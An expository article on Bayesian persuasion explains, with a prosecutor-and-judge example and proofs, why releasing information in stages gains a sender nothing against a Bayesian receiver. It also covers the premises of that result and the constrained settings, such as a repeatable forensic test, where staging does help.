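# Sequential information release in Bayesian persuasion: why it adds nothing, and when it does

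## The persuasion problem and multi-period policies

In economic theory, Bayesian persuasion is the study of influencing a decision purely through information. A sender chooses what information will be revealed, and a receiver observes it, revises her beliefs and acts. The sender does not pay or threaten the receiver and cannot lie about the findings. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) set out the standard model in *Bayesian Persuasion*, intending it to apply to advertising, courts, lobbying and political campaigns.

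In most of those settings, information arrives over several periods, as when a firm runs a series of advertisements or a drug company runs a series of trials. The standard model has only one period. This simplification is harmless if the receiver updates by Bayes' rule (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence) and acts only at the end, because the sender then gains nothing by spreading the information out.

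### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. There are two states of the world, guilty and innocent. The prosecutor and judge share a prior (their belief before seeing any evidence) that the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge gets utility 1 for a just decision and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she then does what the prosecutor prefers. Otherwise the prosecutor would have to raise her belief slightly above 0.5.) The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

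The prosecutor controls the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask the expert witness. Formally, he chooses an experiment, also called an information structure, which is a rule giving the probability of each signal in each state of the world. He can choose any experiment, but he does not know the state when he chooses. The judge sees which experiment he chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result.

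With no investigation, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty stays at 0.3, so she always acquits. With a fully revealing investigation, she convicts exactly when the defendant is guilty, which is 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best experiment is partly informative and has two signals, g and i. If the defendant is guilty, the signal is always g. If the defendant is innocent, it is g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7.

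In a group of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. Signal g comes up for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees g puts the probability of guilt at 30/60, which is just enough for her to convict. Signal i comes up only for the other 40 defendants, all innocent, and she acquits them. She convicts 60% of the defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and her belief after each signal is correct. But the investigation doesn't make her decisions more accurate. She decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones, and she would also have decided 70 correctly by acquitting everyone without an investigation.

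### What Bayes' rule permits

How do we know that 60% is the ceiling? The answer comes from a constraint on the receiver's posteriors, the beliefs she holds after a signal. Write $\mu_0(\omega)$ for the prior probability of state $\omega$, $\pi(s\mid\omega)$ for the probability of signal $s$ in that state, and $P(s)$ for the overall probability of $s$. Bayes' rule gives the posterior

$$\mu_s(\omega)=\frac{\pi(s\mid\omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{P(s)}.$$

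Multiply both sides by $P(s)$ and add up over all the signals. In any given state some signal must come up, so the $\pi(s\mid\omega)$ sum to 1 and what remains is

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\mu_s(\omega)=\mu_0(\omega).$$

The posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors with this property Bayes plausible. In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

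Suppose the judge convicts with probability $c$. Her belief that the defendant is guilty is at least 0.5 when she convicts and at least zero when she doesn't, so her average belief is at least $0.5c$. That average must equal her prior of 0.3, so $c$ cannot exceed 0.6.

Bayes plausibility turns out to be the only constraint. Take any list of posteriors with weights $\tau(\mu_s)$ that average to the prior, and define an experiment by

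$$\pi(s\mid\omega)=\frac{\mu_s(\omega)\,\tau(\mu_s)}{\mu_0(\omega)}.$$

The weighted posteriors add up to $\mu_0(\omega)$, so these numbers sum to 1 in each state and define a valid experiment. Applying Bayes' rule to it returns the posteriors and weights we began with. In the judge example, we want a belief of 0.5 with weight 0.6 and a belief of 0 with weight 0.4. The formula gives signal g a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 if innocent, which is the experiment above.

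The sender can therefore directly choose any distribution of posterior beliefs that averages to the prior, without specifying the subpoenas or laboratory tests that would produce it.

### Concavification

The prosecutor's choice can be shown on a graph with the judge's probability of guilt on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff at that belief on the vertical axis. The graph is a step that rises from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. An experiment with two signals splits the prior into two beliefs, one below it and one above. The prosecutor's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the graph, so he wants the line that is highest there.

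Concavification means finding the smallest concave function that lies nowhere below the payoff graph. This function has the shape of a string pulled taut over the top of the graph. It rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and is level from there. Up to 0.5 its value is twice the belief, so at the prior of 0.3 it equals 0.6. The best experiment produces the beliefs at the two ends of the sloped segment, 0 and 0.5.

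The same picture covers other payoffs. If the graph is concave, the string lies flat on it and the sender does best by revealing nothing; if it is convex, full disclosure is best. If the sender's payoff is proportional to the receiver's belief, the graph is a straight line and no experiment is better than any other, since the average belief cannot change. The argument also holds when the sender and receiver care about the state itself, and when there are more than two states, though the string then becomes a surface, which is harder to draw.

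### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics of Bayesian persuasion is older than the name and began with repeated games. Between 1966 and 1968, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, partly with Richard Stearns, wrote a series of reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on games that two parties play repeatedly while only one of them knows which game it is. The reports were published in 1995 as the book *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. Sorin recalls in a review of the book that they had circulated for decades in hard-to-find copies. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, describes the worry behind the reports, which was that the American side would reveal its information by using it, and that this could be disastrous in the long run.

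Renault (2018), in the encyclopedia entry *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives an example in which the informed player does best by revealing part of his information. There are two equally likely states, and the informed player has two moves. If he openly acts on his knowledge, his opponent soon learns the state and holds him to a long-run average payoff of 0. If he ignores his knowledge, he also gets 0. He averages 1 if he picks a move at random at the start, choosing the first with probability 3/4 in one state and 1/4 in the other, and then plays that move forever. The opponent's belief then moves from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4 and stays there. The informed player can produce any set of beliefs that averages to the prior, a result game theorists call the splitting lemma. The term concavification also comes from Aumann and Maschler.

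Kamenica and Gentzkow credit Aumann and Maschler's earlier work and call its problem mathematically analogous to theirs. Forges accepts the analogy only for the first part of Aumann and Maschler's analysis. In Aumann and Maschler's model, the informed player knows the state and chooses each move in his own interest, so he must have no reason to misrepresent what he knows. Bayesian persuasion doesn't need this condition, because the sender chooses the experiment before learning the state and cannot tamper with the result.

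This is the commitment assumption, and much of the analysis depends on it. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where it roughly holds. *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 US Supreme Court ruling, requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and the major medical journals will consider a clinical trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling patients. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the assumption can be loosened. If the receiver knows which experiment the sender ran and can verify whatever he reports, letting the sender withhold results does not change the possible outcomes. If the sender cannot commit at all, his payoff in the persuasion model is still an upper limit on what he can get by communicating.

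### Policies with several periods

Suppose the prosecutor can investigate more than once. A sequential policy is a tree that starts with one experiment and specifies, after each possible signal, either another experiment or a stop. The choice of later experiments and the number of steps can depend on earlier signals, but every branch must end after finitely many steps. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) uses this definition. The receiver sees every experiment and every signal, and acts once, after the last. The sender's decision to stop depends only on signals the receiver has also seen, so she learns nothing more from it.

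In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2025) works mainly with two rounds of experiments, with the second depending on the result of the first. Kobayashi notes that, because the receiver acts only at the end, choosing the second experiment after seeing the first result is equivalent to fixing the full plan in advance.

Assuming that the receiver acts only at the end is a real restriction. In a short section of the working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) observed that one round of persuasion does as well as many. They added that the problem becomes much more complicated if the receiver acts in every period, because the sender then cares about the receiver's beliefs throughout, and they did not try to solve it.

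The sender gains from sequential release if some sequential policy gives him a strictly higher expected payoff than the best single experiment does. A policy that only does better than the experiment he started with, or than no experiment, doesn't count. The receiver has the same prior, preferences and way of updating under the sequential policy and the single experiment. Expected payoffs are calculated before any result is known, so a prosecutor's wish for another try after a bad result has no bearing on whether a policy with retries was the better plan.

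In Azrieli and Das's trees, the sender can always stop after one experiment, so the best sequential policy is never worse than the best single experiment. In Kobayashi's model, the second round always takes place, though its experiment may be uninformative. An uninformative experiment does not change a Bayesian's belief, but it does change the beliefs of some biased receivers, and for such receivers a compulsory second round can hurt the sender.

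### Why a second try looks valuable

Releasing information in stages seems obviously useful, because the sender can order another test if the first comes out badly. Azrieli and Das also cite laboratory studies in which the timing and repetition of information affected people's decisions.

Some of the intuition probably comes from a different practice, running tests in private and showing only the one that worked. The model excludes this, since the judge knows about every test. But even when all tests are public, retrying can appear to help. Suppose the prosecutor starts with a forensic test that comes out positive for 80% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent. Of our 100 defendants, 38 test positive (24 guilty, 14 innocent). The judge's belief in their guilt rises to about 0.63, and she convicts them. The other 62 include only 6 guilty, and she acquits them all if the prosecutor stops there.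 Suppose he instead orders a second investigation of those 62, designed to give signal g for the 6 guilty and for 6 of the 56 innocent. On seeing g, the judge has a belief of exactly 0.5, so she convicts 12 more. The second investigation has raised the conviction rate from 38% to 50%.

That is much better than the forensic test but still worse than the 60% from one well-designed experiment. The judge needs only even odds to convict, so an experiment can get one innocent defendant convicted for each guilty one. The loss happened in the first round, when the forensic test got 14 innocent defendants convicted along with 24 guilty ones, 10 fewer than it could have.

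A more carefully designed tree avoids the waste. The first experiment gives g for 15 of the 30 guilty defendants and 15 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts those 30, and the policy stops for them. For the remaining 70, of whom 15 are guilty, a second experiment gives g for all 15 guilty defendants and 15 of the 55 innocent ones. She convicts 30 more, which brings the total to 60, the same as before. By the theorem about Bayesian receivers, no tree can produce more than 60 convictions. A third experiment would be useless here because the 40 defendants left are all innocent, the judge is certain of it, and no evidence can move a Bayesian from certainty. Azrieli and Das's receivers never become completely certain of anything, so the prosecutor could continue with them.

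## Replacing a multi-period policy with a single experiment

For any sequential policy, if the receiver updates by Bayes' rule and acts only at the end, some single experiment leads her to the same final beliefs with the same probabilities and gives both players the same expected payoffs. The best sequential policy is therefore no better for the sender than the best single experiment. The proof is a procedure for building the equivalent experiment from the sequential policy.

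### Collapsing a two-round investigation

The judge's prior is again 0.3. The prosecutor's first experiment moves her belief to 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability. At 0.5 she is willing to convict, so he stops. At 0.1 he runs a second experiment, which moves her belief to 0.5 with probability 0.2 and to 0 with probability 0.8.

Her belief can follow three paths. It goes straight to 0.5 with probability 0.5, drops to 0.1 and then recovers to 0.5 with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or drops to 0.1 and then to 0 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Two of these paths end at 0.5, so she finishes there with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4, just as she does under the best single experiment. Ni, Shen and Tang (2023), in *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments*, do the same calculation for policies of any length. They multiply the probabilities along each path, then add the probabilities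 of paths that end at the same belief.

We now know which beliefs the single experiment must produce, but to find the experiment itself we need the probability of each signal for guilty and for innocent defendants. The formula from the previous section (posterior times weight, divided by prior) gives these probabilities. In the first round, 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 5/6 of the guilty and 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 5/14 of the innocent get a "high" signal, and everyone else gets a "low" signal. The second experiment, which starts from a belief of 0.1, gives signal g for all the remaining guilty defendants and 1/9 of the remaining innocent ones, and signal i for the rest.

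A complete history is the full list of signals from the first round to the stop. Multiplying the conditional probabilities along each branch gives this table:

| Complete history | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Overall probability | Judge's final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 5/6 | 5/14 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| low, then g | 1/6 × 1 = 1/6 | 9/14 × 1/9 = 1/14 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| low, then i | 1/6 × 0 = 0 | 9/14 × 8/9 = 4/7 | 0.4 | 0 |

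The "guilty" and "innocent" columns each add up to 1, so the table describes an experiment with three signals. The prosecutor could ask a laboratory to carry out the whole procedure privately and tell the judge, in one report at the end, which of the three histories occurred. The judge would learn the same information as if she had followed the investigation as it happened.

The first two histories leave the judge with the same belief, so the laboratory can use one signal for both. It sends that signal for all of the guilty (5/6 + 1/6 = 1) and 3/7 of the innocent (5/14 + 1/14 = 3/7), as in the prosecutor's best experiment from the previous section.

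### The general proof

Write $h=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ for a complete history. The experiment in round $k$ may depend on the signals before it, so write $\pi_k(s_k\mid\omega,s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})$ for the probability of signal $s_k$ in state $\omega$ after those signals. The probability of the whole history in state $\omega$ is the product

$$\Pi(h\mid\omega)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\pi_k(s_k\mid\omega,s_1,\dots,s_{k-1}).$$

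For $\Pi$ to be an experiment, these products must sum to 1 in each state. We can check this by summing backward from the end of the tree. In each state, the signal probabilities of a final experiment sum to 1, so summing the products over its signals leaves the product of the probabilities along the path to that experiment. Repeating this back to the root gives a total of 1.

Next, the receiver's belief. In each round, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two states by the signal's likelihood ratio, which is the signal's probability in one state divided by its probability in the other. After the whole history, the odds between $\omega$ and $\omega'$ (assuming that neither has been ruled out) are

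$$\frac{\mu_h(\omega)}{\mu_h(\omega')}=\frac{\mu_0(\omega)}{\mu_0(\omega')}\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_k(s_k\mid\omega,s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})}{\pi_k(s_k\mid\omega',s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})}=\frac{\mu_0(\omega)\,\Pi(h\mid\omega)}{\mu_0(\omega')\,\Pi(h\mid\omega')}.$$

The right-hand side is the belief that Bayes' rule gives a receiver who sees $h$ all at once, as one signal from the experiment $\Pi$. Her final belief is therefore the same whether she sees the signals one at a time or together. If any signal rules out a state, that state has probability zero in both cases.

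The receiver holds the same belief after $h$ under both procedures and therefore chooses the same action. The probability that the state is $\omega$ and the history is $h$ is also the same, $\mu_0(\omega)\,\Pi(h\mid\omega)$. Every combination of state and action is therefore equally likely under both procedures. Since both players' payoffs depend only on the state and the action, neither player's expected payoff changes.

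Merging histories with the same posterior only shortens the list of signals, and it requires the receiver to choose the same action at a given belief whichever signal produced it. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, call an equilibrium with this property language-invariant. If the property fails, we can leave the histories separate and the payoffs still match. When it holds, we can usually merge further. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that one signal can replace all the signals that lead to the same action, even if they produce different beliefs, because an action that is best at each of several beliefs is also best at their average. The judge has two actions, so any tree of investigations reduces to an experiment with at most two signals.

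There is also a shorter route to the theorem, through the law of iterated expectations. A Bayesian's expected belief after the next signal is her current belief, so

$$E[\mu_n]=E\big[E[\mu_n\mid s_1,\dots,s_{n-1}]\big]=E[\mu_{n-1}]=\dots=\mu_0.$$

In the example, the beliefs after the second round average to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1, and those after the first round average to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. However many rounds there are, the final beliefs average to the prior, and a single experiment can produce any distribution of beliefs with that average. The 60% ceiling from the previous section therefore applies to every tree.

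The argument still works if the prosecutor tosses a coin to decide which test to order, because we can record the coin's result as another signal in the history. It also works if he sets no upper limit on the number of rounds, as long as the policy is certain to end. There may then be infinitely many possible histories, but their probabilities still sum to 1 and the averages still hold. Ni and colleagues show that a policy that might never end is worse than some policy with a fixed number of rounds, if the sender's payoff is always positive.

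### Why trying again gained nothing

In the two-round investigation, the prosecutor's second attempt at half of the defendants brings him ten more convictions per hundred, but a better first experiment would have included all ten. The first experiment gives a high signal for only 25 of the 30 guilty defendants, along with 25 innocent ones. The second adds the five guilty defendants that the first missed and five more innocent ones.

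The judge also discounts for the failed attempt. At her prior, the odds on guilt are 3 to 7, so she convicts if a result is at least 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. After a low signal, the odds fall to 1 to 9, so the next result needs a likelihood ratio of at least 9. The low signal itself has a likelihood ratio of (1/6)/(9/14) = 7/27, and 7/27 × 9 = 7/3. The combined evidence against a defendant she convicts on the second attempt is therefore exactly as strong as the evidence against one she convicts on the first.

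If the judge instead forgot the low signal and went back to a belief of 0.3, the prosecutor could use the 3/7 experiment on the remaining 50 defendants. The judge would then convict all five guilty ones and about 19 of the 45 innocent ones, bringing the total to about 74 convictions per hundred defendants.

The concavification graph also shows why the prosecutor can't gain from a second experiment when the judge is Bayesian. Let $V(\mu)$ be the height of the taut string at belief $\mu$, which is the most the prosecutor can get with one experiment starting from that belief. If he can run a second experiment, reaching belief $\mu$ after the first is worth $V(\mu)$ to him, so he chooses the first by stretching a string over the graph of $V$. Since $V$ is already concave, the new string coincides with the graph, and his payoff at the prior is still $V(0.3)=0.6$.

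The graph also shows which first experiments reduce the payoff the prosecutor can achieve. The string is straight between 0 and 0.5, so a first experiment that keeps the judge's belief in that range does not reduce the payoff, provided that the prosecutor designs the second one well. In the example, $V(0.1)=0.2$ and $V(0.5)=1$, which average to 0.6. The string bends at 0.5, so a first experiment that leaves some beliefs below 0.5 and others above it causes a loss that no second experiment can recover. The forensic test in the previous section did this. It put 38 defendants at a belief of about 0.63, where $V$ is 1, and 62 at about 0.1, where $V$ is about 0.19, for an average of 0.5.

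Kamenica and Gentzkow prove, as a step towards another result, that the sender cannot gain from a further experiment at any belief that an optimal experiment produces. If he could, he would have done better by including the further experiment in the first one. So if a sender can gain from a follow-up experiment, either his first experiment wasn't optimal or the theorem doesn't cover his situation.

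### A judge with a different prior

So far the prosecutor and the judge have shared a prior. Suppose instead that the prosecutor puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and the judge puts it at 0.2. They know that they disagree, and neither treats the other's opinion as evidence. They agree on how often each test gives each signal for guilty and for innocent defendants.

Alonso and Câmara show that the receiver's posterior is then a fixed function of the sender's. Write $\mu^S$ and $\mu^R$ for the sender's and receiver's posteriors, and $r(\omega)$ for the receiver's prior probability of state $\omega$ divided by the sender's. Then

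$$\mu^R(\omega)=\frac{\mu^S(\omega)\,r(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}\mu^S(\omega')\,r(\omega')}.$$

The experiment does not appear in the formula. With two states, we can see why by using odds. The judge starts with odds of 1 to 4 and the prosecutor with odds of 3 to 7, so the judge's odds are 7/12 of the prosecutor's. Each signal multiplies both by the same likelihood ratio, so the judge's odds remain 7/12 of the prosecutor's after any number of rounds.

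We can therefore redraw the graph with the prosecutor's belief on the horizontal axis. The judge convicts when her odds are even, and at that point the prosecutor's odds are 12 to 7, a belief of 12/19, or about 0.63. The step in the graph moves from 0.5 to 0.63. The rest of the argument is unchanged, because the prosecutor's beliefs still average to his own prior. Under that prior, the best conviction rate is 0.3/(12/19) = 47.5%, and no sequential policy can exceed it. A single experiment achieves this rate by sending signal g for all the guilty and a quarter of the innocent.

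Disagreement can, however, give a sender a reason to run an experiment, because his expectation of the receiver's posterior need not equal her prior. If the prosecutor reveals everything, he expects the judge's belief in guilt to rise from 0.2 to 0.3 on average, because he thinks guilt is more common than she does. He therefore gains if his payoff is proportional to her belief, whereas under a common prior no experiment could raise that expected payoff.

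Alonso and Câmara have a less obvious example, in which the receiver is already more optimistic than the sender. A politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project, whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so their expectations are 1.1 and 1.7. The politician expects full disclosure to lower average effort to 1.1. But she can run a pilot that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, which she thinks has a 90% chance, effort rises to about 1.83. She therefore expects the pilot to raise average effort from 1.7 to 1.8. Splitting it into stages would add nothing to this gain from persuasion.

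The formula requires both players to give positive probability to the same states and to agree on how the experiments work. If they disagree about a test's reliability, the same sender belief can correspond to different receiver beliefs, and we can no longer put everything on one graph.

The redundancy result also holds if the receiver has private information about the state, as long as she can't share any of it with the sender before he chooses his experiments. The sender is then unsure what she will do at a given belief based on the public signals. In their published paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow average his payoff over what she might know, after which the analysis is the same as before. They also extend the model to a group of receivers who all see the same signals.

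### The 2009 working paper

The usual reference for the redundancy result is the extensions section of the 2009 working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion*, which Azrieli and Das cite for this purpose. The published 2011 version kept the extensions on private information and multiple receivers but dropped the one on dynamic mechanisms.

Kamenica and Gentzkow considered a broader class of policies than the trees in this section. In each of $T$ periods, the sender privately observes a signal and then chooses a message to the receiver, and the available types of signal and message can vary by period. The receiver acts after the last message. Any equilibrium leads to some distribution of the receiver's beliefs when she acts, and the sender's expected payoff from her action depends only on that distribution. Their single-period proof therefore applies, and whatever the sender can achieve over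 $T$ periods he can also achieve in one, with an experiment that recommends an action.

*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (Yang and Yang, 2026) calls the point well known. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck, 2021) observes that a multi-phase trial in which the sender freely chooses every phase is equivalent to ordinary persuasion with a larger set of signals, one for each complete history.

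### The premises

The theorem rests on seven premises. Each of them supports a particular step of the proof.

1. The receiver's updating is path-independent, so that she reaches the same final belief whether she processes signals one at a time or all together. This is what allowed us to treat a complete history as one signal. Cripps (2018), in *Divisible Updating*, calls updating rules with this property divisible. Bayes' rule has it because likelihood ratios multiply.

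2. The sender can run any experiment, at no cost. We need this at the end of the procedure, when he runs the collapsed experiment in place of the tree. If the law or his equipment limits him to certain tests, the collapsed experiment may not be among them, though this does no harm if the permitted belief changes are composition-closed (any two in succession are also permitted as one). Fees can matter as well, since a sender may save money by ordering an expensive test only after a cheap one has come out a certain way. Some costs are harmless. Yang and Yang let the sender's payoff depend in any way on the players' final beliefs, which covers costs that depend only on where beliefs end up, and Bayesian receivers still give him no reason to use several stages.

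3. The sender is committed to running each experiment as announced and reporting its result. We relied on this when we calculated the receiver's belief from the probabilities of the signals she saw. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) drops the assumption. The sender there can run extra experiments and hide the results, and the receiver does not know how many he ran. Her belief can then differ from the one that the disclosed results would support at face value, because she may suspect that he concealed others.

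4. There is only one sender. When we replaced the tree with a single experiment, we assumed that nobody would add another one afterwards. Suppose that a defence lawyer can. After the prosecutor's 3/7 experiment gives signal g, the judge's belief is 0.5, and the lawyer can run a test that leaves it just below 0.5 almost every time. Yang and Yang discuss a model in which the second mover wants to minimise the first sender's payoff, and there the first sender can do no better than to reveal everything. For the prosecutor, this means a conviction rate of 30%.

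5. The state is fixed. In multiplying probabilities along a branch, we took every signal to be about the same state. A defendant's guilt does not change during the trial, but a company's finances may change between two announcements, and no experiment in January can reveal what will happen by chance in June.

6. The receiver acts once, at the end. We used this when we worked out payoffs from the final belief alone. If the judge also had to decide on bail after the first round, it would matter whether her belief at that point was 0.1 or 0.5. The single experiment takes her from 0.3 to her final belief without stopping at either.

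7. Neither player cares about the path that beliefs take. The payoff step depends on this too, since the collapsed experiment preserves the final beliefs but not the ones in between. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, study audiences who do care. In their model, a period has more suspense when the next period's beliefs have a higher variance, and more surprise when the current belief is further from the last one. A reader who learns the murderer's name on the first page of a mystery novel ends up with the same belief as one who reads to the end, but has missed most of what the novel was for.

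## Check whether one experiment can do what several can

A sender may be unable to run the single experiment that would replace his tree of experiments. For instance, regulators prescribe some trials, and busy people listen for only a few minutes at a time. Under such limits, staged release can beat the best single experiment he can run, even though the receiver is fully Bayesian.

### A test that is right 75% of the time

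Suppose the prosecutor's only source of evidence is a forensic test that comes out positive for 75% of guilty defendants and 25% of innocent ones. He can repeat the test on the same defendant, and the errors are independent, so an innocent defendant who has tested positive once is no more likely than other innocent defendants to test positive again. The judge sees every result. As before, she starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5.

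The judge's odds on guilt start at 3 to 7. A positive result triples them and a negative one divides them by three, so a positive and a negative cancel. One positive raises the odds to 9 to 7, a belief of 9/16 (about 0.56). The judge therefore convicts as soon as positives outnumber negatives, and the prosecutor stops there.

With one test, the chance of conviction is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4. A second test adds nothing, because a negative result lowers the odds of guilt to 1 to 7 and a positive only brings them back to 3 to 7. But a third test can help, because a second positive raises the odds to 9 to 7. The sequence negative, positive, positive has probability 1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/64 for a guilty defendant and 3/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 3/64 for an innocent one, so it adds 0.3 × 9/64 + 0.7 × 3/64 = 0.075 to the chance of conviction, for a total of 0.475.

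If the prosecutor can retest without limit, we need the probability $h$ that positives ever get one ahead. For an innocent defendant, either the first test is positive, or it is negative and the positives must then gain one to draw level and another to get ahead. Each of those gains has probability $h$, so

$$h=\tfrac14+\tfrac34h^2,$$

which has solutions 1/3 and 1. The smaller one is correct, because the chance of getting ahead within $n$ tests starts below 1/3 and can never climb past it. For a guilty defendant, the equation is $h=\tfrac34+\tfrac14h^2$, with solutions 1 and 3, so $h=1$. The chance of conviction is 0.3 + 0.7/3 = 0.533. Since every plan has to stop somewhere, this is a limit that the prosecutor can approach but not reach. Five tests give 0.503 and seven give 0.516.

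| Plan (per 100 defendants) | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Total convicted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 22.5 | 17.5 | 40 | 75 |
| Up to three tests | 26.7 | 20.8 | 47.5 | 75.9 |
| Unlimited retesting | 30 | 23.3 | 53.3 | 76.7 |
| Best unrestricted experiment | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

Unlimited retesting falls short of 60 because the judge would convict at a belief of 0.5, but the results raise her belief to 9/16. If she ends there with probability $c$ and near zero otherwise, Bayes plausibility gives $c$ = 0.3/(9/16) = 0.533. The size of this loss depends on how far past 0.5 the results take her belief. At a prior of 0.25, one positive result raises it to exactly 0.5, so retesting approaches the unrestricted optimum, a conviction probability of 0.5, compared with 0.375 from one test.

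The three-test plan is still equivalent to a single experiment, one that incriminates 89% of the guilty and 30% of the innocent, but the prosecutor can't order that experiment. If the laboratory offered the three-test procedure as a package, he would gain nothing by ordering the tests one at a time. He would also do better if the laboratory could blur its results. If it reported "positive" for every positive result and for one negative in nine, a "positive" report would leave the judge at even odds of guilt, and a single test would lead to the conviction of 46.7% of defendants.

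### When a limit leaves one experiment sufficient

Yang and Yang give a general criterion. They describe a limit by the belief changes it permits, where a belief change is a rule giving, for each current belief, the distribution of the next one. The permitted set is one-shot sufficient if, for every payoff function and every starting belief, the best permitted change does as well as the best two in succession. Their theorem is that this holds exactly when the set is composition-closed (any two changes in succession are also permitted as one), under four regularity conditions:

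- Doing nothing is permitted.
- The sender may randomise between permitted changes.
- What he does at one belief does not restrict what he may do at another.
- The limit of a sequence of permitted changes is itself permitted.

Under closure, a second round produces no distribution that a single round could not, so no sender gains from it. Conversely, suppose that two permitted changes lead from some belief to a distribution that no single permitted change can produce. By the second and fourth conditions, the distributions that single changes can produce from that belief form a closed convex set. The new distribution lies outside this set, so some payoff function has a higher expected value under it than under any distribution in the set. A sender with that payoff function gains from the second round.

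Closure guarantees that staging is useless for every payoff function, but without closure we know only that staging helps some sender at some belief. For example, it never helps a sender whose payoff function is concave, since he reveals nothing anyway.

If every Bayes-plausible change is permitted, the set is composition-closed, because two changes that each preserve the average belief also preserve it when combined. If only a single fixed test is permitted, the set is not composition-closed. From 0.3, two negative results take the judge's belief to 1/22, which one test cannot do. A sender who wins only if the judge's belief falls below 0.05 would therefore want a second test. The prosecutor does not gain from a second test at 0.3, as we saw, but he does at 1/8, where one test can never lead to a conviction and two do so with probability 0.125. Checking whether one extra round helps at the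 prior is therefore not enough.

Under a privacy rule, one experiment can do what several can. In Yang and Yang's example, which builds on earlier work by Strack and Yang, a doctor wants an insurer to cover a patient, who may be genetically prone to cancer, exposed to chemicals, or healthy. The insurer gains 1 from covering a healthy patient, loses 1 on a genetically prone one and breaks even on an exposed one, so it offers cover if health is at least as likely as genetic risk. The law forbids the doctor to reveal anything about genetic risk. Suppose the insurer starts with probabilities of 0.4 for genetic risk, 0.4 for exposure and 0.2 for health. The probability of genetic risk has to stay at 0.4, so the doctor's best experiment moves the probability of health to 0.4 or 0 with equal chances, and the patient gets cover 50% of the time. Without the law, the patient would get cover 80% of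 the time. More rounds don't help, because if each report in a series keeps the probability of genetic risk at 0.4, so does the whole series.

One experiment can also do what several can under "sample until you choose to stop". A permitted change here is any rule for when to stop drawing from a fixed source of evidence, and stopping, resuming and stopping again is also such a rule. The 75% test fits this description if we count a whole testing programme as one experiment. Whether staging helps the sender can therefore depend on what the sender can commission as one experiment.

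Yang and Yang also find that, with two states and a composition-closed limit, the constrained sender's best experiment is at least as informative as the unrestricted optimum, if that optimum is unique. This holds unless the limit is so tight that it removes all the benefit of persuasion at some prior. With retesting, for example, the judge's belief ends near 0 or at 9/16 instead of at 0 or 1/2, and she decides 76.7 cases correctly instead of 70.

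### Choosing from a list of experiments

Most real lists of available experiments are not composition-closed, and then we have to work out what a sequence can achieve. Ni and colleagues allow any list of experiments with finitely many outcomes, and an experiment may be available only at certain beliefs. (A data provider might be free to disclose a postcode only where it would not identify anyone.) Let $v(p)$ be the sender's payoff if he stops at belief $p$, and $v_n(p)$ the most he can get with $n$ rounds left. Then $v_0=v$ and

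$$v_n(p)=\sup_{e}\sum_j\lambda_j\,v_{n-1}(p_j),$$

where $e$ ranges over the experiments available at $p$, including doing nothing, and leads to belief $p_j$ with probability $\lambda_j$.

As $n$ grows, $v_n$ converges to the smallest function that is never below $v$ and that no available experiment raises on average. If every experiment is available, this function is the taut string from the concavification graph. If only some are available, it may be lower. Any function with these two properties is an upper bound on what the sender can achieve, and such a bound is often easier to find than the exact answer. For the 75% test, 16/9 of the judge's belief, capped at 1, has both properties at every belief that testing can reach from 0.3. Its value at 0.3 is 0.533, so no retesting plan can give the prosecutor a higher expected payoff than that.

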